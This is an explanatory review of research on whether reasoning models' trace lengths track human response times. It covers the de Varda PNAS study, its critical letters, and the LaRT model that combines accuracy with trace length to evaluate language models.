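If trace length behaves like a response time, the items that take people longest should also get the longest traces. To check this, researchers give people and a model the same items, average the human times on each item, and correlate these averages with the model's token counts. Each correlation uses only one model's traces, so differences between models in tokenizer or typical trace length don't affect it.

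An early example, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), adapted the implicit association test, in which people tend to respond more slowly when pairing concepts that clash with their associations. Reasoning models used more tokens on such pairings. Most of the debate began with another study, which covered a much wider range of problems.

### Seven reasoning tasks

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. An earlier version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covers seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives these figures for six of the seven tasks.

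| Task | What the solver does | Items | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | Calculates a result | 84 of each | 60 |
| Syllogisms | Solves deductive logic problems | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Infers one relation from others | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

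The seventh task uses puzzles from the ARC challenge. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a transformation, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The human data come from an existing collection. A different Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counts 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles, about ten per puzzle.

De Varda and colleagues measured human response times in milliseconds and the models' effort in reasoning tokens, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and they repeated the analysis with five others. The released data that Wang used have one scored trace per model and item. The models produced these traces by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding).

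Within a task, the correlation between token counts and average human times was 0.57 on average, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* gives a range from 0.34 to 0.89. De Varda and colleagues also averaged the human times and token counts for each task, and these averages correlated at 0.97 across the seven tasks. Arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and the ARC puzzles were the most demanding.

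The correlation of 0.97 across the seven tasks is weaker evidence than the correlations within tasks, where the items have the same format, although it is quoted most often. With only seven points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.996 under the usual approximation. The tasks also differ in almost every respect, so any quantity that is small for a sum and large for a grid puzzle, such as the amount of information in the problem, would probably correlate strongly with both time and tokens. Within tasks, a correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in average times between items. Some tasks also have few items. With 20 logic problems, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.81.

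The released data include DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace, as a comparison. On the ARC puzzles, its output length was unrelated to human times (rank correlation −0.05). The rank correlations for five reasoning models in Wang's reanalysis were somewhat higher, between 0.16 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V3 solved only 4.5% of the puzzles it gave scorable answers to, so it may have been too weak at the task for its output length to mean much.

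In the hierarchical model's terms, these correlations compare the items' time intensities for people with their time intensities for the language model. Speed doesn't affect the correlations, because it shifts every item by the same amount. A language model that wrote ten times as many tokens on every item would have exactly the same correlation with human times. The correlation also doesn't depend on how steeply length rises with difficulty. It can be perfect even if a hard item takes people 30% longer than an easy one and takes the language model four times as many tokens.

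### When longer questions take longer

People take longer to read a longer question, and a model may write more about it, for example by restating it. Question length alone can therefore make response times and token counts correlate. Arthur (2026) had to deal with this problem in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, because people's response times correlated at 0.669 with item length.

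Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and a later sentence reads, "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The reader has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone. Arthur chose this task because the form of a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is. A model could learn that certain kinds of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one of them, but these stories have no comparable markers.

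There were 160 items, and each of 120 people answered 40 of them. Arthur removed the part of log time and log trace length that item length predicts, then correlated what remained. For human time x, trace length y and item length z, this partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If trace length correlated at 0.5 with item length, item length alone would produce a correlation of 0.33 (0.669 × 0.5) between response time and trace length. Controlling for item length would then reduce a raw correlation of 0.60 to 0.41.

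For the seven reasoning models, the partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33. These are positive and statistically reliable, and similar to some of the original results, such as the correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning that Arthur quotes from de Varda and colleagues. (The second figure lies outside the range quoted earlier, so the two accounts may use different versions of the analysis.)

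When prompted to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3 had a partial correlation of 0.20, lower than any reasoning model's. However, Arthur found no reliable difference between its correlation and DeepSeek-R1's. The test treated the two correlations as coming from separate sets of items, so a test designed for shared items might have been more sensitive. Still, reasoning models do not seem to be the only models that write more about the stories that take people longer.

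People and models also failed on similar items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Noise in a single trace

The same model can write traces of very different lengths on the same item, which weakens its correlation with human times. Arthur ran three models repeatedly at the randomness settings their developers recommend and averaged the token counts. With 25 runs, the partial correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. With ten runs, it rose from about 0.33 to 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1, but that increase could be chance. The correlation for gpt-oss-20b fell to 0.22 at a very high randomness setting.

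Random error in a measure multiplies its correlation with another variable by the square root of the measure's reliability. If noise alone explains why the correlation for gpt-oss-20b rises from 0.41 with one greedy trace to 0.55 with the 25-run average, one trace has (0.41/0.55)², or about 56%, of the average's reliability. A single trace per item is therefore a fairly poor measure of how much the item demands, even from the model that wrote the trace.

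Averaging makes a much larger difference in the content moderation study, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, by the sociologist Thomas Davidson. In the experiment, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The choices had no verifiable right answer, but Davidson made some of them harder by putting the same slur in both posts, so that people had to weigh other details. This increased people's response times by 31% and the models' token counts by 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B).

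The correlation between a person's response time and a model's trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. It was 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of offensive terms, and 0.72 to 0.88 without the pairs that used the same slur twice.

The two sets of figures are compatible. The 28 combinations averaged about 970 decisions each. If the combination accounts for only 5% of the variation in individual log times, the rest comes from differences between people, distractions and other features of the posts. Averaging 970 decisions would shrink that remaining variance to about a thousandth of its size, so the combination would account for 98% of the variation in the averages. The high correlations are good evidence that the same kinds of comparison are demanding for both people and models, but they don't imply that a model's trace on one pair of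 posts predicts how long a particular moderator will take over it.

### A task where the match fails

Token counts mostly did not match human response times in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), which tested intuitions about invented Italian words. In one experiment, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and decided which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In another, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants, and each model answered every item three times under each of two prompts.

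In the first experiment, the correlation between the length of o4-mini's reasoning and human response times was 0.28 under one prompt and 0.23 under the other. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.16. DeepSeek-R1's four correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.21. Only the 0.28 correlation was statistically significant, and eight tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time if they were independent. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote more on items where people disagreed with each other, but only in the second experiment.

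A study with 50 items would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only slightly more than half the time, so these results can't rule out a weak relation. But a correlation as strong as the 0.57 average is unlikely for DeepSeek-R1 on this task, since even its highest estimate has a confidence interval with an upper limit of about 0.46.

The models may have had little to reason about. Depending on the prompt, o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on 16% to 32% of the items, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 32% to 52%. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. In the first experiment, neither model agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance. Chen, Loca and colleagues suggest that tokenizers often split an invented word at places that hide the parts Italian speakers respond to. If so, people and models faced different problems, and there was no reason to expect the same items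 to be hard for both.

### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply by de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarize the whole exchange.

Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour is not evidence of a similar mechanism, since a bird and a car can produce correlated behaviour without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had not claimed a shared algorithm, and that the match between human response times and model token counts is "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining". Their claim is about how the two systems distribute effort. People and models could both put more effort into harder problems because those problems need more steps, whatever the steps are. This reply seems right, but it considerably limits what the comparison can show. If the mechanisms can differ, the usual explanations for slow human answers,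 such as caution or fatigue, don't automatically apply to long reasoning traces.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that if longer traces reflect necessary work, shortening them should reduce accuracy. They varied the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b on six of the original tasks, using its effort settings and a condition with no reasoning trace, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit numbers, although people took longer to add double-digit numbers. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues also pointed to long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2.

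They attribute this to training data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model could then reproduce the usual length for a type of problem without needing the extra computation.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and reflects the main features that make a problem complex, while trivial sums show only the minimum length a model writes. Davidson adds that many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, also learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and get rewards for correct solutions, so copying is not the only influence on length. In the content moderation task, the posts were about equally long and had no standard solutions to copy. Davidson accepts that models might have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons, but trace length would still be useful for finding difficult cases.

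The accuracy result is hard to interpret on easy tasks. Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because the reasoning models got nearly everything right, which left little room for extra reasoning to improve accuracy. Arthur found that more effort did improve accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive items. But near-perfect scores do not explain why removing the trace lowered accuracy so little. If gpt-oss-120b could solve most of these problems without writing any reasoning, the length of its trace did not measure the work it needed to do. Trace length could still indicate which problems take people longer, as question length does.

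In the third letter, Yueqing Hu argued that reasoning traces might be "performative scaffolding". Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can help the model reach an answer without describing how it did so. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict human response times even if the trace is not a faithful record, just as people's descriptions of their own thinking can be informative even if they are incomplete. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct.

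Hu's objection is a serious problem for reading a trace to learn how a model reasoned, but less serious for counting its tokens. Padding distorts comparisons of token counts only when its share of the trace varies with something other than the item's demands, for example if a model writes elaborate introductions to one kind of problem but not another.

### Effort settings and imitation training

Hu and Wang then tested the relation directly by giving six of the original tasks, all except the ARC puzzles, to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. If more reasoning makes a model allocate its tokens in a more human way, the correlations between token counts and human response times should rise with effort. If too much reasoning distorts the allocation, they should peak at medium effort.

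The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly differed between settings, while the correlation across the six tasks stayed at about 0.89. Hu and Wang compared the within-task correlations for each pair of settings using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did, which is below the usual threshold of three for moderate evidence.

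The test is weakest on arithmetic, where the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low. Traces of nearly identical length will have nearly identical correlations with human times, whatever the reason for the correlation. The effort setting changed trace length more on formal logic and relational reasoning, but the changes were still small compared with the differences between tasks. Even a large change might not have affected the correlations, since doubling the length of every trace, for example, would have left them unchanged. The experiment could therefore detect an effect only if the setting changed how the model divided its tokens among items.

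Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting works as an upper limit and that training determines how many tokens each item gets. This fits their data, but the tasks may have been too easy to require extra reasoning. In the deep-thinking experiments, higher effort did make gpt-oss-120b more accurate on harder problems.

The analysis of arithmetic problems is more persuasive because it compares particular features of the problems. People took longer on average when a problem involved subtraction instead of addition, required carrying, had three numbers instead of two, or used two-digit numbers. Testing each feature separately for digits and words, and for each of the two models, gives 16 comparisons at each of the three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of the 48 comparisons. Since the effort setting barely affected arithmetic traces, this is closer to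 16 comparisons repeated three times than to 48 independent ones, but near-complete agreement across 16 comparisons is still persuasive.

Carrying significantly slowed people down when the problems used digits, but not when they used words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. A rule that assigned more text to arithmetic than to some other subject wouldn't produce this difference between digits and words. The results on double-digit addition conflict with those of Vankov and colleagues, who compared 12 problems.

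Hu and Wang also cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Token counts from the teachers, which were trained with reinforcement learning, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times. The students still wrote long reasoning traces, but their average correlation was only 0.34.

This makes it less likely that the match comes from copying demonstrations of suitable length, since the students were trained directly to do that and did much worse. It doesn't rule out the explanation that Vankov and colleagues prefer, because a correlation of 0.34 is still substantial and imitation may account for it. The students may also have done worse because they are less able. If most items are hard for a student, or its mistakes lead to long detours, its trace lengths will reflect its own difficulties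 more than people's.

### Item demand without speed or effort

On tasks that people and models solve in broadly similar ways, an average token count is a usable estimate of an item's time intensity, β. Its usefulness depends on what else the analyst knows. In the abductive data, item length alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in average human times. Adding gpt-oss-120b's token counts raises this to about 61%, while adding DeepSeek-R1's instead raises it to only about 51%. An exam board might use such estimates to plan the time limit for a new test, but it would still need to try the items on people.

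The correlation between a model's token counts and human response times can't support a claim about the model's speed, because a much wordier model would have the same correlation. To compare models' speeds, an analyst has to compare how much they write on the same items.

A match between human response times and trace lengths across items also doesn't show whether a long trace on a particular item was a thorough attempt or an unproductive one. The ARC puzzles that took people longer also got somewhat longer traces from reasoning models. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for people and shorter for the models.

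## A joint model fitted to language models

Xu and colleagues, statisticians at Columbia University and the University of Michigan, released the Latency-Response Theory model (LaRT) in December 2025 and later revised it. LaRT estimates language models' abilities from their right and wrong answers and from how much each writes compared with the others on the same items. On all four mathematics benchmarks that Xu and colleagues tried, more capable models wrote more, and LaRT's estimates were more precise than those of ordinary IRT. How much the extra precision can be trusted depends largely on why the more capable models wrote more.

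### The equations

LaRT adapts van der Linden's hierarchical model and has three parts:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

ln T ~ Normal(ω − φτ, λ)

(θ, τ) ~ Normal(means 0, variances 1, correlation ρ)

T is the trace length in tokens. The symbols correspond to those of the hierarchical model as follows.

| LaRT | Hierarchical model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | θ | Ability |
| τ | τ, divided by its standard deviation | Speed |
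| a | a | Discrimination |
| b | −a × difficulty | Easiness |
| ω | β | Time intensity |
| φ | One value for all items | How strongly speed affects length on this item |
| λ | 1/α² | Variance of log length among equally fast models |

The main addition to van der Linden's model is φ. Suppose a language model of average speed has a median trace of 2,000 tokens on each of two items. A model one standard deviation slower has a median of about 3,300 tokens on the item with φ = 0.5 and 5,400 on the item with φ = 1. The gap between wordy and concise models can therefore be wider on some items than on others, though each item's φ scales the gap by the same factor for all models.

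LaRT has no guessing parameter, which is reasonable when models must supply an answer instead of choosing an option. It also has no population distribution for the items. Xu and colleagues treat each item's parameters as separate unknowns, so an item's time intensity can't serve as evidence about its difficulty, although it can in van der Linden's model.

They keep conditional independence, so length affects the ability estimate only through the model's overall speed.

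### Can the data determine the parameters?

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Xu and colleagues prove that LaRT is identifiable if at least three items have a non-zero a, at least three have a non-zero φ, and the a values and the φ values each have a positive sum.

The need for three items is easiest to see with trace lengths. Under LaRT, the covariance between log lengths on two items is the product of their φ values. If the covariance is 0.5 for items A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C, then φ² for A is 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.25, so φ is 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.2 for C. With only A and B, the analyst would know only that the product is 0.5, and the values could be, for example, 0.5 and 1.0 or 0.25 and 2.0.

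The condition on the sums fixes the direction of each scale. Reversing the sign of every φ and every speed leaves the predicted lengths unchanged but changes the sign of ρ. With a positive sum, a higher τ means shorter traces overall.

Individual items can still have a negative a, which means more able models are more likely to get them wrong. Xu and colleagues found a few such items and suggest the answer key or the grading was wrong. Land and Bikel searched for a similar pattern in their audit of benchmarks, and about 95% of the 200 items that showed it most clearly were mislabelled.

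The theorem guarantees that enough data would determine the parameters if LaRT were true. It is not evidence that LaRT describes language models well.

### Fitting the model

To calculate how probable the data are under LaRT, an analyst would have to average over every possible ability and speed of every test taker, which is too slow to do directly. Xu and colleagues use stochastic approximation expectation-maximization (SAEM), which replaces the averaging with random draws:

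1. Find rough starting values by extracting the dominant pattern from the table of answers and the table of log lengths.
2. Given the current item parameters and ρ, draw a plausible ability and speed for each test taker.
3. Treat these draws as the true values, and work out how well any possible set of item parameters and ρ would explain the data. Average this function with those from earlier rounds. In round t the new function gets a weight of 1/t, so every round counts equally.
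4. Choose the item parameters and ρ that maximize the average, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.
5. Hold those values fixed and find the most probable ability and speed for each test taker.

One draw per test taker is enough in each round because averaging removes most of the noise. The starting values also matter. In simulations, a more traditional version that gave full weight to each new draw for the first 20 rounds sometimes produced very inaccurate values of a and b.

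An analyst can repeat step 5 alone for a new model that answers some of the calibrated items. The item parameters and ρ then come entirely from the earlier models.

### The models and benchmarks

Xu and colleagues ran more than 80 open models, with roughly 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of high-school competition problems, listed here from easiest to hardest: MATH500 (500 items), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). Each model answered under two prompts, one with an instruction to give a "clear and concise" step-by-step solution and the other with a worked example and no instruction to be concise.

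Each pairing of a model and a prompt counts as a separate test taker. The 82 models gave 164 pairings, and Xu and colleagues removed those with no correct answers, which left 138. They counted the tokens before the final answer with each model's own tokenizer and capped responses at 10,240 tokens. They also applied a mild repetition penalty, because some models otherwise repeated themselves until they reached the cap.

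Many of these models are not reasoning models. The "traces" from Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, for example, are ordinary worked solutions. The list also includes reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Why did abler models write more?

The estimated correlation between ability and speed is strongly negative on all four benchmarks. It is weakest on MATH500 and stronger on the harder benchmarks. Xu and colleagues set the correlation to −0.8 in simulations meant to resemble these data. That value is stronger than any correlation van der Linden lists for human tests, where the most negative was −0.65.

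Xu and colleagues take the pattern to mean that stronger reasoning needs longer traces and that harder questions need more computation. This is plausible, but mixing reasoning and non-reasoning models in one sample could produce much of the correlation on its own. Training a model to reason usually makes it more accurate at mathematics and its responses much longer. Suppose half the test takers are reasoning models, and the two groups' averages differ by 1.8 standard deviations of the full sample in both ability and speed. The overall correlation would then be about −0.8 even if length and ability were unrelated within each group.

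In that case, trace length would mainly show whether a model was a reasoning model. It wouldn't help compare two reasoning models, but LaRT would still give a higher ability to the one with longer traces. Kaiser and colleagues' puzzle results make this a serious possibility, since models that used more tokens on the puzzles were not reliably more accurate. One check is to estimate ρ separately for reasoning models and for the others.

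The stronger correlation on hard benchmarks could also arise because weak models fail quickly on very hard items. Typical trace length rises from MATH500 to AIME24 but not from AIME24 to AIME25, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some models failed to produce a valid chain of reasoning on AIME25 and gave short wrong answers. Such failures would make the correlation more negative whether or not the longer traces were useful.

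The test takers are also less independent than LaRT assumes. At least 27 of the 82 models belong to the Qwen family or are built on it, and most models probably appear twice, once for each prompt. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had answer patterns correlating at 0.8 or more. If the estimated correlation is −0.8, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.73 with 138 independent test takers and from about −0.92 to −0.55 with 20. The correlation would clearly be negative even with 20, so the dependence raises less doubt about its sign than about whether it would hold in a new family of models. Xu and colleagues suggest a multilevel version of LaRT in which related models share a prior distribution.

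### Comparisons with ordinary IRT

Xu and colleagues compared LaRT with an IRT model that they fitted in nearly the same way, so differences in the algorithm shouldn't explain the results. When they used a limited set of items to predict how models would do on unseen ones, the prediction error was 0.183 with LaRT and 0.269 with IRT, about a third lower with LaRT. Across five sets of items, the variance of the ability estimates was 2.01 with LaRT and 2.34 with IRT, or 14% lower with LaRT. When they calibrated the items with 50 to 125 test takers, LaRT did better overall, but IRT did better with 75.

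The prediction result is the most convincing. Trace lengths would be very unlikely to improve predictions of right and wrong answers this much unless they carried information about these models' ability. It would be useful to compare LaRT with an IRT model that also includes whether each test taker is a reasoning model. If that model predicted equally well, LaRT's benefit would come mostly from identifying which models are reasoning models.

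The calibration results are harder to interpret. The benefit of using length should shrink gradually as the number of test takers grows, so there is no clear reason for IRT to do better with 75 test takers and worse with other numbers. The differences may be small compared with the chance variation from which models were in each group.

In simulations with 50 items and 100 to 500 test takers, LaRT recovered ability and the item parameters more accurately than IRT. When Xu and colleagues generated answers and lengths from distributions that LaRT does not assume, it still ranked abilities better than a correctly specified IRT model, and ranked easiness only slightly worse. These simulations are useful checks on the algorithm and the choice of curves. But every simulated test taker came from a single population with one correlation between ability and speed, so they don't show what happens when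 that correlation differs between groups of models.

### How much length adds

For a model whose speed is known, Xu and colleagues derive the precision of the ability estimate as

precision = 1/(1 − ρ²) + I

where I is the information in the answers. In ordinary IRT, the first term is 1. As in the hierarchical model, trace lengths add ρ²/(1 − ρ²) however long the test is, which comes to about 1.8 when ρ = −0.8 and 4.3 when ρ = −0.9.

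An item with a = 0.75 whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability contributes about 0.36 to I, so an addition of 4.3 equals about 12 such items. That is a large addition to a 30-item AIME test but not to MATH500, where the correlation is also weakest. In the simulations, LaRT's advantage likewise shrank as the test grew from 20 to 200 items and as the correlation weakened from −0.8 to −0.2.

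Length can also change the estimates considerably. Suppose two models give identical answers that on their own imply θ = 0, but one is wordy (τ = −1) and the other concise (τ = 1). With ρ = −0.9, speed alone predicts an ability of 0.9 for the wordy model, with a precision of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. If I = 10, the combined estimate is

(5.26 × 0.9 + 10 × 0) / (5.26 + 10) = 0.31

For the concise model it is −0.31. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of information.

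| Information in the answers | Wordy model | Concise model | Standard error with lengths | Standard error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If ρ applies to these two models, 0.31 and −0.31 are better estimates of their abilities than zero. But LaRT also implies that such models should be rare, because among test takers whose answers are this informative and point to average ability, about 95% should have a speed between −1 and 1. Both models are at the edge of that range. An analyst might reasonably suspect that one of them pads its reasoning or that the other is unusually efficient. LaRT doesn't adjust for this and just averages the evidence from the answers with the evidence from length.

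The reported standard error can then be misleading. If the wordy model's true ability were 0 and its extra length were padding, its nominal 95% confidence interval with I = 10 would contain the true value only about 82% of the time.

### Three Qwen models

Xu and colleagues illustrate the changes in ranking with three models on AIME25, all under the prompt that asks for concision.

| Model | Correct, out of 30 | Average tokens | Order by IRT | Order by LaRT |
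|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

They attribute the Instruct model's rise to its greater use of computation. Qwen3-32B wrote 41% more than the Instruct model, got the same number right, and stayed in third place. They think this shows that LaRT balances length against the items' difficulty and discrimination instead of simply rewarding longer answers.

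Qwen3-32B's position shows that average length and the number of right answers don't determine the order. IRT also places it below the Instruct model, presumably because it got different items right. LaRT uses log lengths and gives more weight to items where length is a better measure of speed, so a few very long traces can raise the average token count without much affecting the estimated speed.

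The data don't support either order well, though. With I = 10 and a = 0.75, one more correct answer raises an IRT estimate by about 0.11, roughly a third of its standard error. The three models differ by at most one correct answer, so evaluators would do better to treat them as tied on this benchmark.

The cap may also have affected Qwen3-32B. Its average of 8,333 tokens is fairly close to the limit of 10,240, which suggests that the evaluators cut off some of its traces. Xu and colleagues call the limit generous because reference solutions in the MATH data set rarely exceed 1,000 tokens, but those solutions leave out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model writes down. Because a cap makes very wordy models look both less accurate and faster than they are, it could raise or lower the estimated correlation.

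### Consistency and validity

Xu and colleagues use "validity" to mean the consistency of rankings across benchmarks. Psychometricians would usually call this reliability, and use "validity" for whether a score measures what the tester wants to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If an exam board added each candidate's height to their mathematics score, the results would be more consistent from one exam to the next but worse measures of mathematical ability.

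Trace length could improve consistency in a similar way. A model that writes a lot on one set of mathematics problems probably writes a lot on the next. With I = 10 and ρ = −0.9, the answers get 66% of the weight in the LaRT estimate and 91% in the IRT estimate. The rest goes to speed in LaRT and to the general average in IRT. If a model's estimated speed is the same on every set, its LaRT estimates will have about half the variance between sets that its IRT estimates have, whether or not length is related to that model's ability. The 14% reduction in variance is therefore weak evidence that LaRT measures ability better.

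A better test would use a separate measure of ability, such as accuracy on several hundred new problems. The analyst could estimate abilities from 30 items, once with trace lengths and once without, and see which estimates better predict that accuracy. The reduction in prediction error is evidence of this kind, but it would be more persuasive if it also appeared among reasoning models alone, or in a family of models that the analyst left out when estimating ρ.

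### An incentive to write more

If a leaderboard used LaRT, developers could raise a model's score by lengthening its reasoning traces, without making it more accurate. For the model with I = 10 and ρ = −0.9, if φ = 1 on every item, doubling the length of its traces lowers its estimated speed by ln 2, or 0.69, and raises its estimated ability by 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. One more right answer would raise its estimated ability by 0.08, so doubling the traces has the same effect as nearly three more right answers on a test of about 30 items.

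A developer could do this by telling the model to check every step twice, raising the effort setting, or using a tokenizer that splits text more finely. A human candidate who waits before each answer risks running out of time, but a developer only has to pay for the tokens.

The incentive to pad traces is strongest when an evaluator scores new models against items that are already calibrated, because ρ and the expected lengths are then fixed. Refitting LaRT would correct for some kinds of padding. If every developer doubled every trace, ω would absorb the change and nobody would gain, although they would all pay for twice as many tokens. If only some developers padded their traces, the correlation would probably weaken over time and LaRT would give less weight to length, but until then the developers who didn't pad would be at a disadvantage.

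Even without any gaming, the scoring rule conflicts with the prompt that asks for a concise solution. A model that follows this prompt will look faster than an equally accurate model that ignores it, so LaRT will give it a lower ability estimate. Van der Linden's model raises the same fairness problem for slow or fast workers, but here the evaluator asked for the behaviour that lowers the score.

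Exam boards can compromise by using response times only to calibrate the items, and the same approach would work with reasoning length. Better estimates of the calibrating models' abilities should still improve the estimates of a and b, and a developer would gain nothing by making a new model write more.

### Where the method helps

LaRT is most useful when an evaluator can use only 20 or 30 items, or has too few models to calibrate a benchmark precisely. Xu and colleagues also found items that barely distinguish models by accuracy but clearly distinguish them by reasoning length. Often nearly every model gets such an item right, or nearly every model gets it wrong, so the item provides almost no information in ordinary IRT.

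Older results from Epoch AI suggest how length might help with such items. On a mock AIME, Claude 2 scored 3% with an average output of 364 tokens, and the open model Tülu 3 70B scored 4% with 971. These scores barely distinguish the two models, but on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Claude 2 scored 12% and Tülu 3 scored 43%. Output length on the mock AIME was therefore a better clue to their mathematical ability than accuracy was. A single pair of models, released in 2023 and 2024, can't show how often this happens.

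The December 2025 version of LaRT proposed a similar use at the other extreme, where models solve nearly every item on a benchmark and length might still distinguish those with identical answers. This seems much more doubtful, because a model has little need for a long solution to a problem that is easy for it. Xu and colleagues note that some of the best models in their sample wrote less on simpler problems, and that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 slowed down sharply as the benchmarks got harder. On an easy enough benchmark, the most capable models could therefore write the least.

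This limits how well LaRT can measure the strongest models of late 2026, which solve these competition problems easily. Suppose such a model has a 99% chance of solving each of 30 items with a = 0.75. Its answers contribute only about 1.2 to the precision of its ability estimate. If the evaluator carries over a correlation of ρ = −0.9 from smaller models, the prior based on length contributes 5.3, more than four-fifths of the total. The ranking would depend mainly on a correlation that Xu and colleagues estimated from different models, on problems that were hard for those models. To apply LaRT to the strongest models, an evaluator would need harder items and a new estimate of ρ from models of that class. There are few such models, and many of them are closely related, so ρ would be hard to estimate well.

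LaRT still appears to be the only published model that fits accuracy and trace length jointly for language models. Others have extended IRT in different ways. For example, *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, combines it with scaling laws, which predict how performance changes as developers use more resources. The paper separates a model's ability from the characteristics of the questions, which makes it possible to estimate these laws with fewer evaluations.

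### Long traces that end in wrong answers

Xu and colleagues identify another problem with their own model, LaRT. It assumes that ability and speed have the same relation in every language model, but some language models reason at length on hard items and still get the answer wrong. LaRT will therefore overestimate the ability of a language model whose traces are long mainly because its reasoning is unproductive. Xu and colleagues propose a mixture model, similar to Wang and Xu's model of guessing, in which right and wrong answers can have different distributions of trace length.

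Such an extension would drop the assumption of conditional independence, and the analyst would have to estimate how length and correctness are related within an item. The LaRT data are not well suited to this, because each model answered each item only once under each prompt. An unusually long trace might mean that the item was especially hard for that model or that this attempt went badly. Repeated attempts by the same model at the item can help distinguish these explanations.

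## Trace length and correctness on the same question

Several research groups have compared the lengths of models' right and wrong answers. The wrong answers are usually longer, though mixing easy and hard questions can produce this result on its own.

### Pooled comparisons

*The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor o3-mini (at medium and high effort) on 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The analysis controlled for the branch of mathematics and for four tiers of difficulty. Each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

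They conclude that more capable models use their tokens more effectively. This seems right for o3-mini at medium effort, which was more accurate than o1-mini even though the two models' correct answers had traces of about the same length. The figure at high effort is smaller mostly because high effort at least doubled the token counts, so 1,000 tokens made up a much smaller share of a typical trace. Halving 1.96 gives 0.98, which is already close to the 0.81 at high effort.

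Difficulty still varies a lot within each of the four tiers, and this variation may explain these results, as Ballon and colleagues acknowledge.

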